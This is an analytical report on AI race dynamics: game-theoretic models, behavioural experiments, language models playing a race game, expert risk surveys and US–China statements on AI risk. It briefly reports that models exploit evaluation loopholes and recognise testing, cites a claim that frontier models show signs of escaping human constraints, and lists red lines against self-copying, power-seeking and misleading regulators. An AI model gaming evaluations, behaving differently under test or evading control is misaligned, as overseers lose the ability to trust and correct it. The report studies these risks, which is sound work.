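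Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can make it harder for firms to stop together. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, the two can stop together on an agreed date. If it takes between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. If it takes less than about 0.56 units, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a willing rival will soon see it and follow. Partial transparency could therefore undo an agreement that would have worked when neither side could check on the other well.

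This result depends on the assumption that a developer that stops can't restart. Developers can usually restart training after a pause, so the model with reversible speeds seems to describe a temporary slowdown better. The model in which stopping is permanent fits a company that would lose its staff, funding or data centers if it stopped.

### More developers, and safety research that takes effort

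The base model also assumes that there are only two firms, that they are equally able to advance, and that safety research improves at the same rate whatever they do. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, changes these assumptions and is much less hopeful. In Gan's model, several labs compete while AI progresses from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing top human scientists. Safety knowledge grows with time and with the computing power that labs devote to it, so a slower lab reaches each level of capability knowing more about how to handle it.

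Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He fits the model so that three competing labs spend half their computing power on capability research. They finish in 18 months. Under a common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and face a 6% chance of catastrophe. If only one lab adopted that rule, its rivals would cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall only to 57%. One lab's restraint achieves about 27% of what the common rule would.

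In this model, labs would break a voluntary pledge to follow the rule, because each lab bears only part of the danger it creates but keeps the advantage of arriving early. A lab acting alone would accept another month's delay only if it lowered the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points, while labs acting jointly would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25 points.

Gan's model differs from Fudenberg and Koh's mostly in timing. In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share for the whole period, so it can't punish a rival for breaking a pledge. Real labs can respond, but in an 18-month race they would have little time to do so if it took months to notice a hidden speedup and catch up.

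More competitors make the problem worse. With the same fitted model, two labs would face a 53% chance of catastrophe, and four or five would face 81%. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that adding firms shifts resources from safety to speed. They think that if one firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In Gan's model, however, rivals may respond to a small slowdown by speeding up if the prize is small.

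Gan examines sharing discoveries as well as revealing progress. If every lab published its capability findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and all would choose the pace of the common rule even without an enforcer. Delayed or partial publication would restore some of the reward for racing. Immediate publication would also help foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out.

### Paying for safety through an intermediary

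Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes speeding up safety research instead of asking labs to slow down. The proposal builds on Tan's model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), in which greater danger does not deter two labs from racing to deploy AGI first. A disaster would hurt both labs equally whichever of them caused it, so it does not affect a lab's choice between going first and going second.

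Suppose that deployment costs 1, the second lab to deploy gets 20% of the prize, AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, and each lab loses 10 in a disaster. By the formulas in Tan's model, the labs rush to deploy once the prize is worth 2.1, although the first to deploy loses on average until it is worth 4.7. Doubling the loss from a disaster raises that break-even point to 7.8 but doesn't change the point at which the labs rush. Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion about the effect of danger because the leader in their model can reduce the risk by slowing down, whereas a lab that holds back in Tan's model leaves its rival to create the same risk.

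Kapelko's intermediary would pair labs that could profit from sharing computing power, data or research findings, and charge a fee for each deal. Because these deals would speed up AI development, the fee would equal the extra damage expected from the deal, and the money would go to safety research. Labs would join voluntarily because the intermediary would save them the cost of finding and negotiating deals themselves. The threat of exclusion from future deals would discourage them from going around it. If the fund had enough money and the research it paid for did not advance capabilities, the range in which labs deploy at an expected loss would eventually disappear. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the fund would raise *g* and so favor pacing.

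The weak point is the fee, which has to cover the expected damage yet stay below what the labs gain from a deal. Kapelko expects the gains to exceed "any reasonable fee", but if the damage includes human extinction, the correct fee could be more than any lab would pay. Kapelko acknowledges that there is no accepted way to calculate it. Safety research can also help build more capable systems, and if too much of the funded work does so, arranging more deals cannot make the scheme work. Export controls and political hostility would also keep American and Chinese government programs from dealing with each other through the intermediary, so the scheme could do little about the race between them.

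## What do people do when they play these games?

The models above describe players who calculate their best replies exactly. Real people may be more generous or more careless, so researchers have paid volunteers to play similar games. Many of these experiments are about climate change. In the basic version, group members risk losing their money unless they collectively give up enough of it in time.

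### A target that everyone can see

Milinski and colleagues introduced this game in 2008. Six people each receive €40 and play ten rounds. In each round, each player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, an average of €20 per player, they all keep what they have left. If it falls short, they lose that money with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the version.

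A player who pays €20 keeps €20 if the others pay too. If nobody pays, each can expect to keep €36 when the danger is 10%, €20 when it is 50% and €4 when it is 90%. Paying together is therefore clearly worthwhile only at 90%. Even then, only about half the groups reached the target, and most groups failed overall, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeated the 90% version and added unequal wealth. The players still had to trust one another, and they had no way to communicate.

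Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, let some groups communicate a little. They ran the 50% version with 240 students in 40 groups. A computer made everyone's choices for the first three rounds. In half the groups, the players could then announce how much they meant to give, and they could do so again after round seven. Nobody had to keep these pledges. In half the groups, the computer also created inequality, by taking €12 from three players and nothing from the other three. The numbers of groups that reached the target were:

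| | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal wealth | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal wealth | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

In total, 13 of 20 groups succeeded with pledges and 7 of 20 without. If pledges made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favor would appear about 6% of the time, so the evidence that they help is suggestive. The players mostly kept their word. In the unequal groups, the second pledges averaged €32.60 per group for the last three rounds, and the groups then paid an average of €31.80.

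Richer players in successful groups also gave more early on, averaging €3.17 in the first free round compared with €2.06 in groups that failed, and by the end they had paid about as much in total as the poorer players. Of the poorer players, 90% thought that the richer ones should give more, but only 62% of the richer players agreed. A developer or country that leads in AI might likewise have to make the first and larger sacrifice. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the side that is behind is harder to keep in a pause.

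Talking probably helps most with people who already want to cooperate. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes another such experiment. Sharing feelings and expectations improved results because cooperative players kept cooperating when their group fell behind, but it had no effect on committed free riders.

### Knowing where the danger begins

People can agree that a danger exists without knowing where it starts. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students into 40 groups of ten to find out how much this matters. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group bought too few, each member lost €15. The students first proposed a non-binding group target and made a non-binding pledge. They then decided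 once how many chips to buy.

| Chips needed | Loss per student if the group falls short | Groups that avoided the loss | Average pledge | Average purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 14.7 | 15.1 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 14.4 | 15.6 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 15.8 | 7.7 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 15.5 | 8.0 |

Where the table gives a range, a spinning wheel picked the value after the students had bought their chips. Students cooperated just as well without knowing the size of the loss, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't know the threshold. When they knew the threshold, 98% of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, and both failures happened because one student bought far fewer than pledged. When they didn't know it, more than three-quarters of students broke their pledges.

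The payoffs explain the difference. Suppose the group needs exactly 150 chips and the other nine students have bought 15 each. If the tenth student buys fewer than 15, they lose €15, and even buying none saves them only €5.25 (the price of 15 chips minus the payments they would have brought in). But if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, or €0.20 with the chip's own payment, while an expensive chip costs €1. The ten students together gain €2 from each chip, so the group would do best to buy all 200. But no student gains by paying for the expensive ones, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again instead of a stag hunt.

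Scientists don't have to locate the threshold perfectly to avoid this. With the payoffs above, an expensive chip is worth its price to the buyer if the range is narrower than about 16 chips, such as 143 to 157. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested the prediction that cooperation succeeds on one side of such a dividing line and fails on the other, and found strong support for it. Even a wide range helps. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* found that people contribute more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is none.

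The students who failed agreed about the danger. They all knew that a threshold existed and that it lay between 100 and 200. They proposed an average target of about 166 chips, then bought fewer than half that many. The proposed targets didn't help because there was no penalty for missing one unless the group also fell below the real threshold. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms know where the safety threshold is and can pace themselves along it. If AI experts agree that some level of capability is dangerous but place it anywhere within a wide range, developers' situation may be closer to that of the failing groups.

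Even the smallest possible loss in the experiment, €10, was well above the €5.25 that a student could save by buying nothing. The finding about the size of the loss therefore does not cover rivals who disagree about whether avoiding the danger is worth what they would have to give up.

Barrett and Dannenberg varied only what the students knew, so their experiment is good evidence about the effect of that knowledge. It's weaker evidence about how often governments would fail. The students decided only once, so they could not respond to cheating as rivals do in the repeated models above. They were also playing with money they had just been given, and had no voters or shareholders to answer to. And they could not change the rules, as governments can. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest, for example, that a treaty could restrict trade with countries that stay out, so that joining benefits even a country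 that would otherwise leave the work to others.

### A race between two companies

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online to play their race game, and 340 finished. The players, paired at random, took the roles of companies competing for "technological supremacy". In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them 1 step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. After five rounds, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

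Winners, including those who tied, could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The risk was proportional to how often they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The table compares what two players could expect to earn with what people did from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Points each if both always choose Unsafe | Points each if both always choose Safe | How often people chose Unsafe |
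|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61 | 59 | 64% |
| 60% | 27 | 59 | 56% |
| 90% | 7 | 59 | 56% |

People were far less sensitive to the danger than the theory predicts. They chose Unsafe just as often at 90% as at 60%, although their screens showed the risk they had built up. The small difference at 10% is uncertain because it might partly reflect who was playing. The researchers added that version later, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two. However, neither nationality nor willingness to gamble in a separate task significantly predicted players' choices.

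The best predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe was the opponent's last move. The odds were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Such copying can spread restraint as well as recklessness, which gives some support to the strategies in the repeated models, where each side holds back as long as the other does.

The evidence is weaker for the effect in the title, that falling behind makes people act less safely. The estimates fit this effect for players who had just chosen Safe, but the result is barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point in the opposite direction. Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their planned tests found nothing, and they caution that the patterns do not establish causes.

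Unlike a single decision about chips, this design can show how people react to a rival's moves. But a setback in the game hurt only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe could also kill the people who lost the race. The players could not talk, make an agreement or inspect each other's work, and they risked only a few pounds. The results are therefore most relevant to companies that compete without an agreement and expect an accident to hurt mainly themselves.

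### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the race against copies of themselves. In the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and 54% for its GPT-5.4-nano. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%, while three of Google's Gemini models chose it between 73% and 83% of the time.

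GPT-5.4-nano behaved differently from people despite having a similar average. Its opponent's last move contributed only 7% of the weight in a statistical model predicting its choices, compared with 48% for people. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, which is much closer to the theory than people's choices were. The models also varied less than people from one race to the next. When Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns, people used all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 used only two.

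Telling a model that its company's executive was very tolerant of risk, rather than very cautious, raised its use of Unsafe by 50 to 98 percentage points. It is unclear how well the models followed the race. In a separate test that the seven models did not take, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Anyone who used language models to predict how executives would behave could get almost any answer by changing the model or prompt.

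### Experts playing governments and companies

Role-playing exercises give players more freedom and often involve people who know the subject. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of an exercise called Intelligence Rising, which three of the researchers ran between 2020 and 2024. A typical game had 8 to 12 players in four teams, representing the US and Chinese governments and technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, the teams chose policies and divided up their AI research, and they could keep some actions secret. Late in the game they could deploy AI roughly equivalent to AGI, and a dice roll helped determine whether it was safe.

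In at least 10 games, most players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 most were training to do so. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is common. Yet no team in the 43 games delayed deployment over safety concerns, even though the person running the game explicitly offered that choice in almost all of them. Company teams often urged governments to take safety seriously while neglecting it in their own research.

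Cooperation was easiest within a country. Chinese companies usually acted as one with their government, and American companies often entered partnerships with theirs, especially late in the game. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. The person running the game then secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one party with a lot of research capacity chose to cheat. Rushed deals near the end seldom satisfied both governments. An agreement had the best chance when teams recognized the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict verification. Even then, a change of party in the White House could undo the trust.

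The same three people helped design the exercise, ran it, judged the players' moves and drew the lessons from it. They had filled in reports on only 17 of the 43 games, and they do not count the agreements that teams made or broke. The rules also encouraged racing, because they set conditions for victory and let companies get ahead of any government that did not act early. The teams' refusal to delay is therefore partly a product of the game. Players may also have done what they imagined a ruthless company would do, knowing that nobody would be hurt.

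Unlike the students with their chips, these players could negotiate, spy, take over companies and design their own treaties. The exercise is therefore better for finding ways an agreement could fail than for estimating how often agreements would fail.

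## How much agreement about AI danger is there, and on what?

In the experiments above, the researchers told the players how likely disaster was, or at least where it might begin. Developers and governments have to judge the danger for themselves. Two governments might both accept that AI could kill everyone but disagree about how likely that is (1% or 30%, say) or how soon the dangerous systems will arrive (next year or in the 2050s). Even if they agreed on both, they might want different remedies.

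### That a catastrophe is possible

The most widely shared view is that AI could be dangerous. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Some company leaders have used stronger language on their own. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Elon Musk of xAI has called AI a fundamental risk to civilization. These leaders have stayed in the AI race despite their concerns, and Musk has indicated that he takes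 part because it would happen without him anyway.

Prominent Chinese scientists share the concern. Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought together senior Chinese and Western researchers, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. At their Venice meeting in September 2024, they declared in the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that loss of human control or malicious use of advanced AI could be catastrophic for all of humanity. These scientists chose to attend meetings about AI safety, so their agreement is poor evidence of what typical Chinese or Western researchers think. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an admiring account of the Venice meeting, Gardels sees a growing divide between the field's founders, who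 fear the technology most, and the people now scaling it up.

More than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, and over 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of its advisory panel, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The experts found that models had become better at exploiting loopholes in evaluations and at recognizing when someone was testing them. They also judged that AI agents could not yet work alone long enough to make loss-of-control scenarios real, though the time they could work alone was growing rapidly, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*.

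The contributors agree on much of this evidence but not on what to conclude from it. The first edition, in January 2025, reported that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. The 2026 edition still calls the overall course of AI "deeply uncertain", according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026).

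### How likely it is

The largest survey of AI researchers is now three years old. In October 2023 Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Different groups of them estimated the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" under three wordings:

| What the question asked about | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
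| Future AI advances causing it | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high figures. The median answer to the second question was higher than the median answer to the first, even though the second question describes only one of the ways AI advances could cause the disaster. Because the answers vary with the wording in this way, they are rough impressions, and a difference of a few percentage points between two groups means little.

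About 68% of the respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of those optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Estimates from well-known figures vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a range from effectively zero to near certainty, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%.

Critics object to the survey's questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to take part. He declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them took the existential-risk perspective for granted, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Only about one in seven of those invited took part. If others declined for the same reason, the published figures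 are too high.

Researchers give different answers when a survey doesn't list scenarios for them. A University College London survey asked researchers an open question about what worried them, and they mostly named misinformation, job losses and surveillance, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). That blog is weak evidence for the 3% in its headline. The answers it describes are compatible with those from surveys that list scenarios, since a researcher can think extinction is 5% likely and still mention misinformation first because it is already happening.

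Under the general rule described earlier, someone facing a 5% risk of catastrophe would still race if they considered catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good, but would prefer joint restraint if they considered it 99 times as bad. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. With the payoffs in the earlier table, restraint becomes a best reply only at the very top of his range.

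The surveys also don't measure how much danger a race adds, which is the most important input to the models. A developer that thinks AI would be equally dangerous at any speed has no safety reason to slow down, however high it puts the risk. Another might put the total risk at only 5% but attribute nearly all of it to haste. Even if the two agreed on the total, neither could infer from that whether the other wanted to slow down.

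### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the best-developed dissent. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, and argues that its effects will take decades because better methods have to become useful products, and then people and organizations have to change how they work. In hospitals, courts and other settings where errors can do serious harm, safety rules and the need for real-world experience slow this down further. Society would therefore have time to find and correct problems.

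They also doubt that greater intelligence would by itself give an AI system power over people. In their view, power depends on access to money, machinery and institutions, which people can limit through audits, monitoring and restricted permissions without first solving the problem of giving AI the right goals. They don't think anyone has a sound method for estimating the chance of extinction. They argue that policy should aim at resilience, the ability to withstand many kinds of accident and misuse, because keeping powerful AI in a few hands would create a single point of failure and reduce competition.

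Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI can do serious harm, so the dispute is mainly about the kind of danger and its remedy. Rapid progress on difficult tests doesn't refute them, since they expect adoption to be slow even when capabilities improve quickly. Their argument is weaker for dangers that arise inside a frontier developer, because a company that uses AI to automate its own research doesn't have to wait for hospitals or courts to adopt it. But if they are right, joint restraint would have serious drawbacks and add little safety, and a government that found them persuasive would have no reason to seek it.

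### How soon

Expert forecasts of timing disagree even more than those of likelihood. The researchers in the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked instead about automating every occupation, they gave a median date about 69 years later. The two dates ought to be close, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the gap to framing. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey a year before. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions had hardly changed, but the researchers had seen ChatGPT in the meantime.

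In 2025, experts on a newer panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute disagreed widely about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them gave it at least an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it at most 30%.

The experts predicted that 23% of the panelists would, in 2030, pick the "rapid" progress scenario as the closest match to reality. This is the panel's most quoted result, but it is quoted as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. The institute corrected its report after criticism, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

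The Venice statement is worded broadly enough to cover this disagreement. It says experts agree that AI matching or surpassing human intelligence is likely within "the coming decades", and that many expect it imminently. A government that expects such AI in 20 years can sign this alongside one that expects it in two. But the first government has little reason to accept burdensome limits now, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, rivals who start pacing late may be too far above the safety threshold to slow down at all.

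### What should be done

Researchers agree most on doing more safety research. About 70% of those in the 2023 survey thought it should have a higher priority. The survey also asked which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Advocates of a slowdown often cite these researchers' warnings, but most of the researchers didn't choose a slower pace. Opinion may have changed since 2023, particularly inside the companies, but the staff statement of July 2026 can't show how much, because only supporters signed it.

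The Singapore Consensus shows that experts from rival countries can easily agree on a research agenda. It began with a conference in April 2025 that drew on researchers from 11 countries, including the United States and China, and a new edition appeared in July 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers how to assess risks, how to build trustworthy systems and how to keep control of them once they are in use. Its topics include loss of control and secure facilities for testing models. Better tests help every developer, and developers can work on them without slowing down. The Consensus is therefore useful, but it is weak evidence of whether the same people would accept limits on their own countries' AI.

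The International Dialogues went further. In Beijing in March 2024 the participants proposed five red lines, things that no AI system should be able to do or should do:

1. copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, which includes building new systems as capable as itself;
2. take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
3. substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
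4. carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
5. consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other lines.

These are the most specific limits that leading Chinese and Western scientists have endorsed together, but words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "consistently" don't make clear where each limit lies. The scientists wrote in Venice that they needed "further scientific consensus on risks and red lines". Developers who accepted the red lines could therefore end up like the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment who didn't know the threshold.

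Developers are also trying to do something close to what the red line on self-improvement prohibits. According to the July staff statement, which Jack Clark of Anthropic reprinted, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Neither aim necessarily breaches the red line, because people might still approve and assist each step. Whether the line restrains anyone will depend on how much human involvement counts as enough.

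Sources differ even on how much the scientists want spent on independent safety research. Gardels gives the target as a third of spending on AI research and development, but in an archived copy of the Venice statement, it is only "a significant fraction".

### What Washington and Beijing say

President Trump has not expressed a settled view of the danger. After meeting Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, he said they had discussed working together on "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). In September two Anthropic researchers warned that AI could lead to human extinction. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to CNA's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026). Later that month he told the United Nations that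 he would encourage the technology rather than rein it in, according to Stan's *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026). On November 9 the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (2026) reported that he had again called the risks exaggerated and had said they could be controlled. On November 20, just after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he said that the two "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", and said of superintelligence that "it may be too super".

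His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has spoken of the danger more consistently. In a speech on November 10, he described risks that the US and China share and said he wanted human judgment "firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An official in Beijing trying to judge how worried Washington is could reach opposite conclusions depending on whose remarks they read and from which week.

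Official Chinese warnings about AI have grown stronger. In January the People's Daily (2026), the Communist Party's newspaper, published a conversation with the AI researcher Zeng Yi on why superintelligence was attracting attention worldwide. Qing Yuan (2026) gave a stronger warning on November 16 in *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, an essay in the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*. Qing wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website (2026) repeated the passage eleven days later. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

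The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. Qing Yuan gives more space to deepfakes, attacks on power and water systems, the gap between rich and poor countries, and American export controls. The proposed remedies include better monitoring and "red lines" that nobody may cross, but not slower AI development. Qing Yuan argues that countries should start with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health, and build trust from there, but concedes that a shared willingness to govern AI doesn't easily lead to shared rules. Some readers may also see the essay as the journal's opinion rather than a change in policy.

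The essay is fairly good evidence that concern about losing control of AI has become acceptable inside the Party, because it was written in Chinese for Party readers. American officials might suspect that China warns of catastrophe to slow the United States, which is ahead, but that suspicion fits a speech to foreign diplomats better. The essay is much weaker evidence that Chinese leaders would give anything up because of this concern.

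Analysts who compare the two governments' risk lists find considerable overlap. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished, identifies four dangers that recur across the major powers:

- cyberattacks, including attacks on nuclear command systems;
- help with biological and chemical weapons;
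- mass persuasion and manipulation;
- highly autonomous systems that their operators cannot predict or control.

The article's heading describes these four risks as ones that "nobody disputes", but its text describes loss of control as the most debated and the hardest to define. The other three mostly concern what people might do with AI. The United States and China can each keep capable models away from terrorists without slowing their own development, and each would want to do so whatever the other did. Loss of control gives them the most reason to limit AI development together, but it is also the risk they agree on least.

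### What the two publics think

American voters seem more worried than their president. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 voters, 70% agreed with the statement the researchers and executives had signed two months earlier. Only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with it in a 2024 survey, so the result depends a good deal on who is asked. Respondents also don't have to give anything up to agree that something should be a priority.

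The closest comparison for China concerns everyday products rather than extinction. In a 2024 Ipsos survey cited by Stanford University's AI Index, 83% of Chinese respondents and 39% of Americans thought that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. Online samples in China lean toward educated city dwellers, and people who like AI products can still fear superintelligence. But if the gap is real, Chinese leaders face less public pressure for restraint than American leaders do.

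### Shared belief or common knowledge?

The belief that AI could be catastrophic is probably close to common knowledge among leading scientists and Western company heads, who have signed the same public statements, seen one another's names there and discussed them for years. They agree much less, even privately, on how likely a catastrophe is or when it might come. Experts agree on research and testing as remedies, but not on how fast to develop AI.

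The two governments are further from common knowledge even about the possibility. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that on September 24, with Xi at the White House, Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards the same day to keep AI under human control. Trump had either misunderstood Xi's view or chosen to misdescribe it, and either way Xi had reason to doubt that Trump knew what Xi believed.

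In May, a column in Townhall (2026) proposed that both presidents acknowledge, in one sentence of a joint statement, that they shared the risk. The columnist had met many Chinese officials who already understood that they did. Trump's remark in November about joint guardrails is the nearest the two sides have come to such a statement, but he made it alone, and jacquesthibs found little more detail in China's short record of the meeting. Officials in both capitals may now fear losing control of AI without having good reason to think that the other side's leaders fear it enough to stop.

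## Did earlier scientific agreement lead to shared restraint?

In 1987 governments agreed to limit a group of industrial chemicals that scientists suspected of destroying the ozone layer, and those chemicals have since almost disappeared from use. In 1988 a conference of scientists and officials called for deep cuts in carbon dioxide, but emissions kept rising for decades. Experts supported both warnings, so expert agreement alone can't explain the different outcomes.

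### How experts change what states want

The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, gave the best-known account of how such warnings can work. An epistemic community, as he defined it, is a network of professionals with recognized expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share:

1. values that give them a reason to act;
2. beliefs about what causes the problem;
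3. standards for judging evidence;
4. a common effort to solve the problem through policy.

Officials who face a new technical problem may not know what their country's interests are, so they ask experts. They may take the experts' advice directly or use the experts' explanation to work out what they want. If officials in several countries consult the same network of experts, their policies can converge. If members of the network also gain posts in ministries and international bodies, their influence can last after the original alarm fades. In the games described above, the experts change how the players see their payoffs.

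Critics think this view overstates the influence of knowledge and understates that of power. According to *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013), they doubt that experts can easily reach policymakers, and they suspect some experts of serving their own careers or their countries' interests. They also argue that experts bargain and join coalitions like everyone else in politics. Haas himself accepted that the distribution of power limits what experts can achieve.

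Cross argues that experts are more persuasive when they are cohesive, and lists other conditions that researchers have found to help, such as respected quantitative data and access to top decision-makers. AI safety researchers have some access to company heads, but AI experts as a group do not share the causal beliefs and standards of evidence on Haas's list, and many of them work for the companies they would restrain.

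### Five attempts at restraint

The table compares five cases at about the time when scientists or governments first agreed on restraint.

| Case | How firm was the science? | Who had to act? | What did restraint cost? | Could others see cheating? | What happened to outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, 1987 | Strong theory, unproven cause | A few chemical producers at first, later nearly all countries | High at first, then falling | Mostly | Members could not trade the chemicals with them |
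| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Hypothetical risk | A small group of laboratories | Some months' delay | Partly | Disapproval, then loss of funding |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Clear that they could kill, disputed military value | All states, above all the two superpowers | Little for the US, more in Soviet eyes | Hardly | Nothing |
| Heritable genome editing, 2015 | Clear that it was not yet safe | Any capable laboratory or clinic | Little for most | Hardly | It depended on national law |
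| Climate, from 1988 | Strong and growing stronger | Nearly every country and industry | Very high | Mostly | They could gain industry from members |

### Ozone: a treaty ahead of the science

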